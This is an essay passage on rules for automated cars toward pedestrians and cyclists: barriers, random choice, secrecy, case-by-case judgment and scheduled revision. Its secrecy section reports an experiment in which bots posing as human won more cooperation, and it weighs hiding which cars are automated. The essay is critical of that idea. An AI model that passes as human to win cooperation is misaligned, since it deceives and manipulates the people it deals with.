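Barriers can prevent encounters altogether. In the flood-plain example, Kydland and Prescott observe that people build houses because no law prohibits it. With such a law, the government would not need to threaten to withhold the dam. A fence along a road similarly keeps people out without any threat from cars. Most people can see it and it works the same way every day, but it delays slower walkers more. A 200-metre detour takes about two and a half minutes at 1.3 metres per second and more than four minutes at 0.8. Closing the street to cars would make drivers and passengers take the detour instead.

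### Using chance or secrecy

Kydland and Prescott note that a random policy is sometimes best when people react to it, but is never necessary when nothing reacts to it. When a car and a pedestrian are both waiting and neither has priority, the car could harmlessly choose at random who goes first. A published 50 per cent chance for each would treat them equally, although they may still need a signal to show who goes first. Choosing at random whether to brake for someone in the road would bring back the deliberate risk of collision.

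Keeping a rule secret may preserve people's caution for a while. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* describes an experiment in which bots that pretended to be human persuaded more people to cooperate, but cooperation fell once the bots revealed what they were.

A company might therefore benefit from hiding which of its cars are automated or how they respond. But residents would eventually learn the rule from experience, while visitors would not, so secrecy would affect the two groups unequally. It would also make unfair weights harder to detect. And a secret commitment lacks the advantage Schelling describes.

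### Judging each case

*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) starts from cases in which a rigid rule seems wrong, such as an automated car behind a cyclist travelling at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal. The paper's software scores possible trajectories by how well they satisfy a policymaker who wants the car to obey the law, a driver who wants to save time and a cyclist who wants safety and comfort.

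Equal weights did not protect the cyclist, because overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. With other weights, different trajectories scored highest. Being able to inspect each part of the score helps an auditor, but the cyclist can't see the weights and would find it hard to predict whether the car was about to overtake.

Judging each case separately also brings back time inconsistency. Like the government on the flood plain, a car that always does what is best now will accommodate people who have already put themselves in its way. This is often right, particularly when someone is in danger, but it gives others a reason to put themselves in its way too. Judging case by case is most useful in situations the designers did not foresee.

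### Revising the rule on fixed dates

A company could also keep its rule fixed until an announced date, measure how people have reacted, and then revise it. People would have time to learn the rule, and the company could correct its mistakes. But if the company only refitted the rule to the latest behaviour each time, it would repeat the cycle of re-estimation that Kydland and Prescott describe.

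Deaths are too rare to guide such revisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that it would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car causes no more than one fatality per billion hours, and that any change to the planning software would restart the count. A company would have to use more common events, such as people stepping into the road or cars braking hard, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that near-accidents may be a poor guide to the rarest and most difficult crashes. They also point out that a simulator accurate for one driving policy may be wrong about another, because the new policy could confuse human drivers in ways the simulator does not include.

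Comparing different rules in different cities would give better evidence, but the company would temporarily be treating residents unequally. If it published the rules, the measurements and the revision date, people could at least see what it was testing and object.

The company might still be tempted to change the rule early when a more aggressive one looked profitable. A regulator could control the schedule for changes and refuse early ones, except for urgent changes that make the cars safer. The company would then be in a similar position to the buyer in Schelling's example, whose board of directors cannot meet again for several months.
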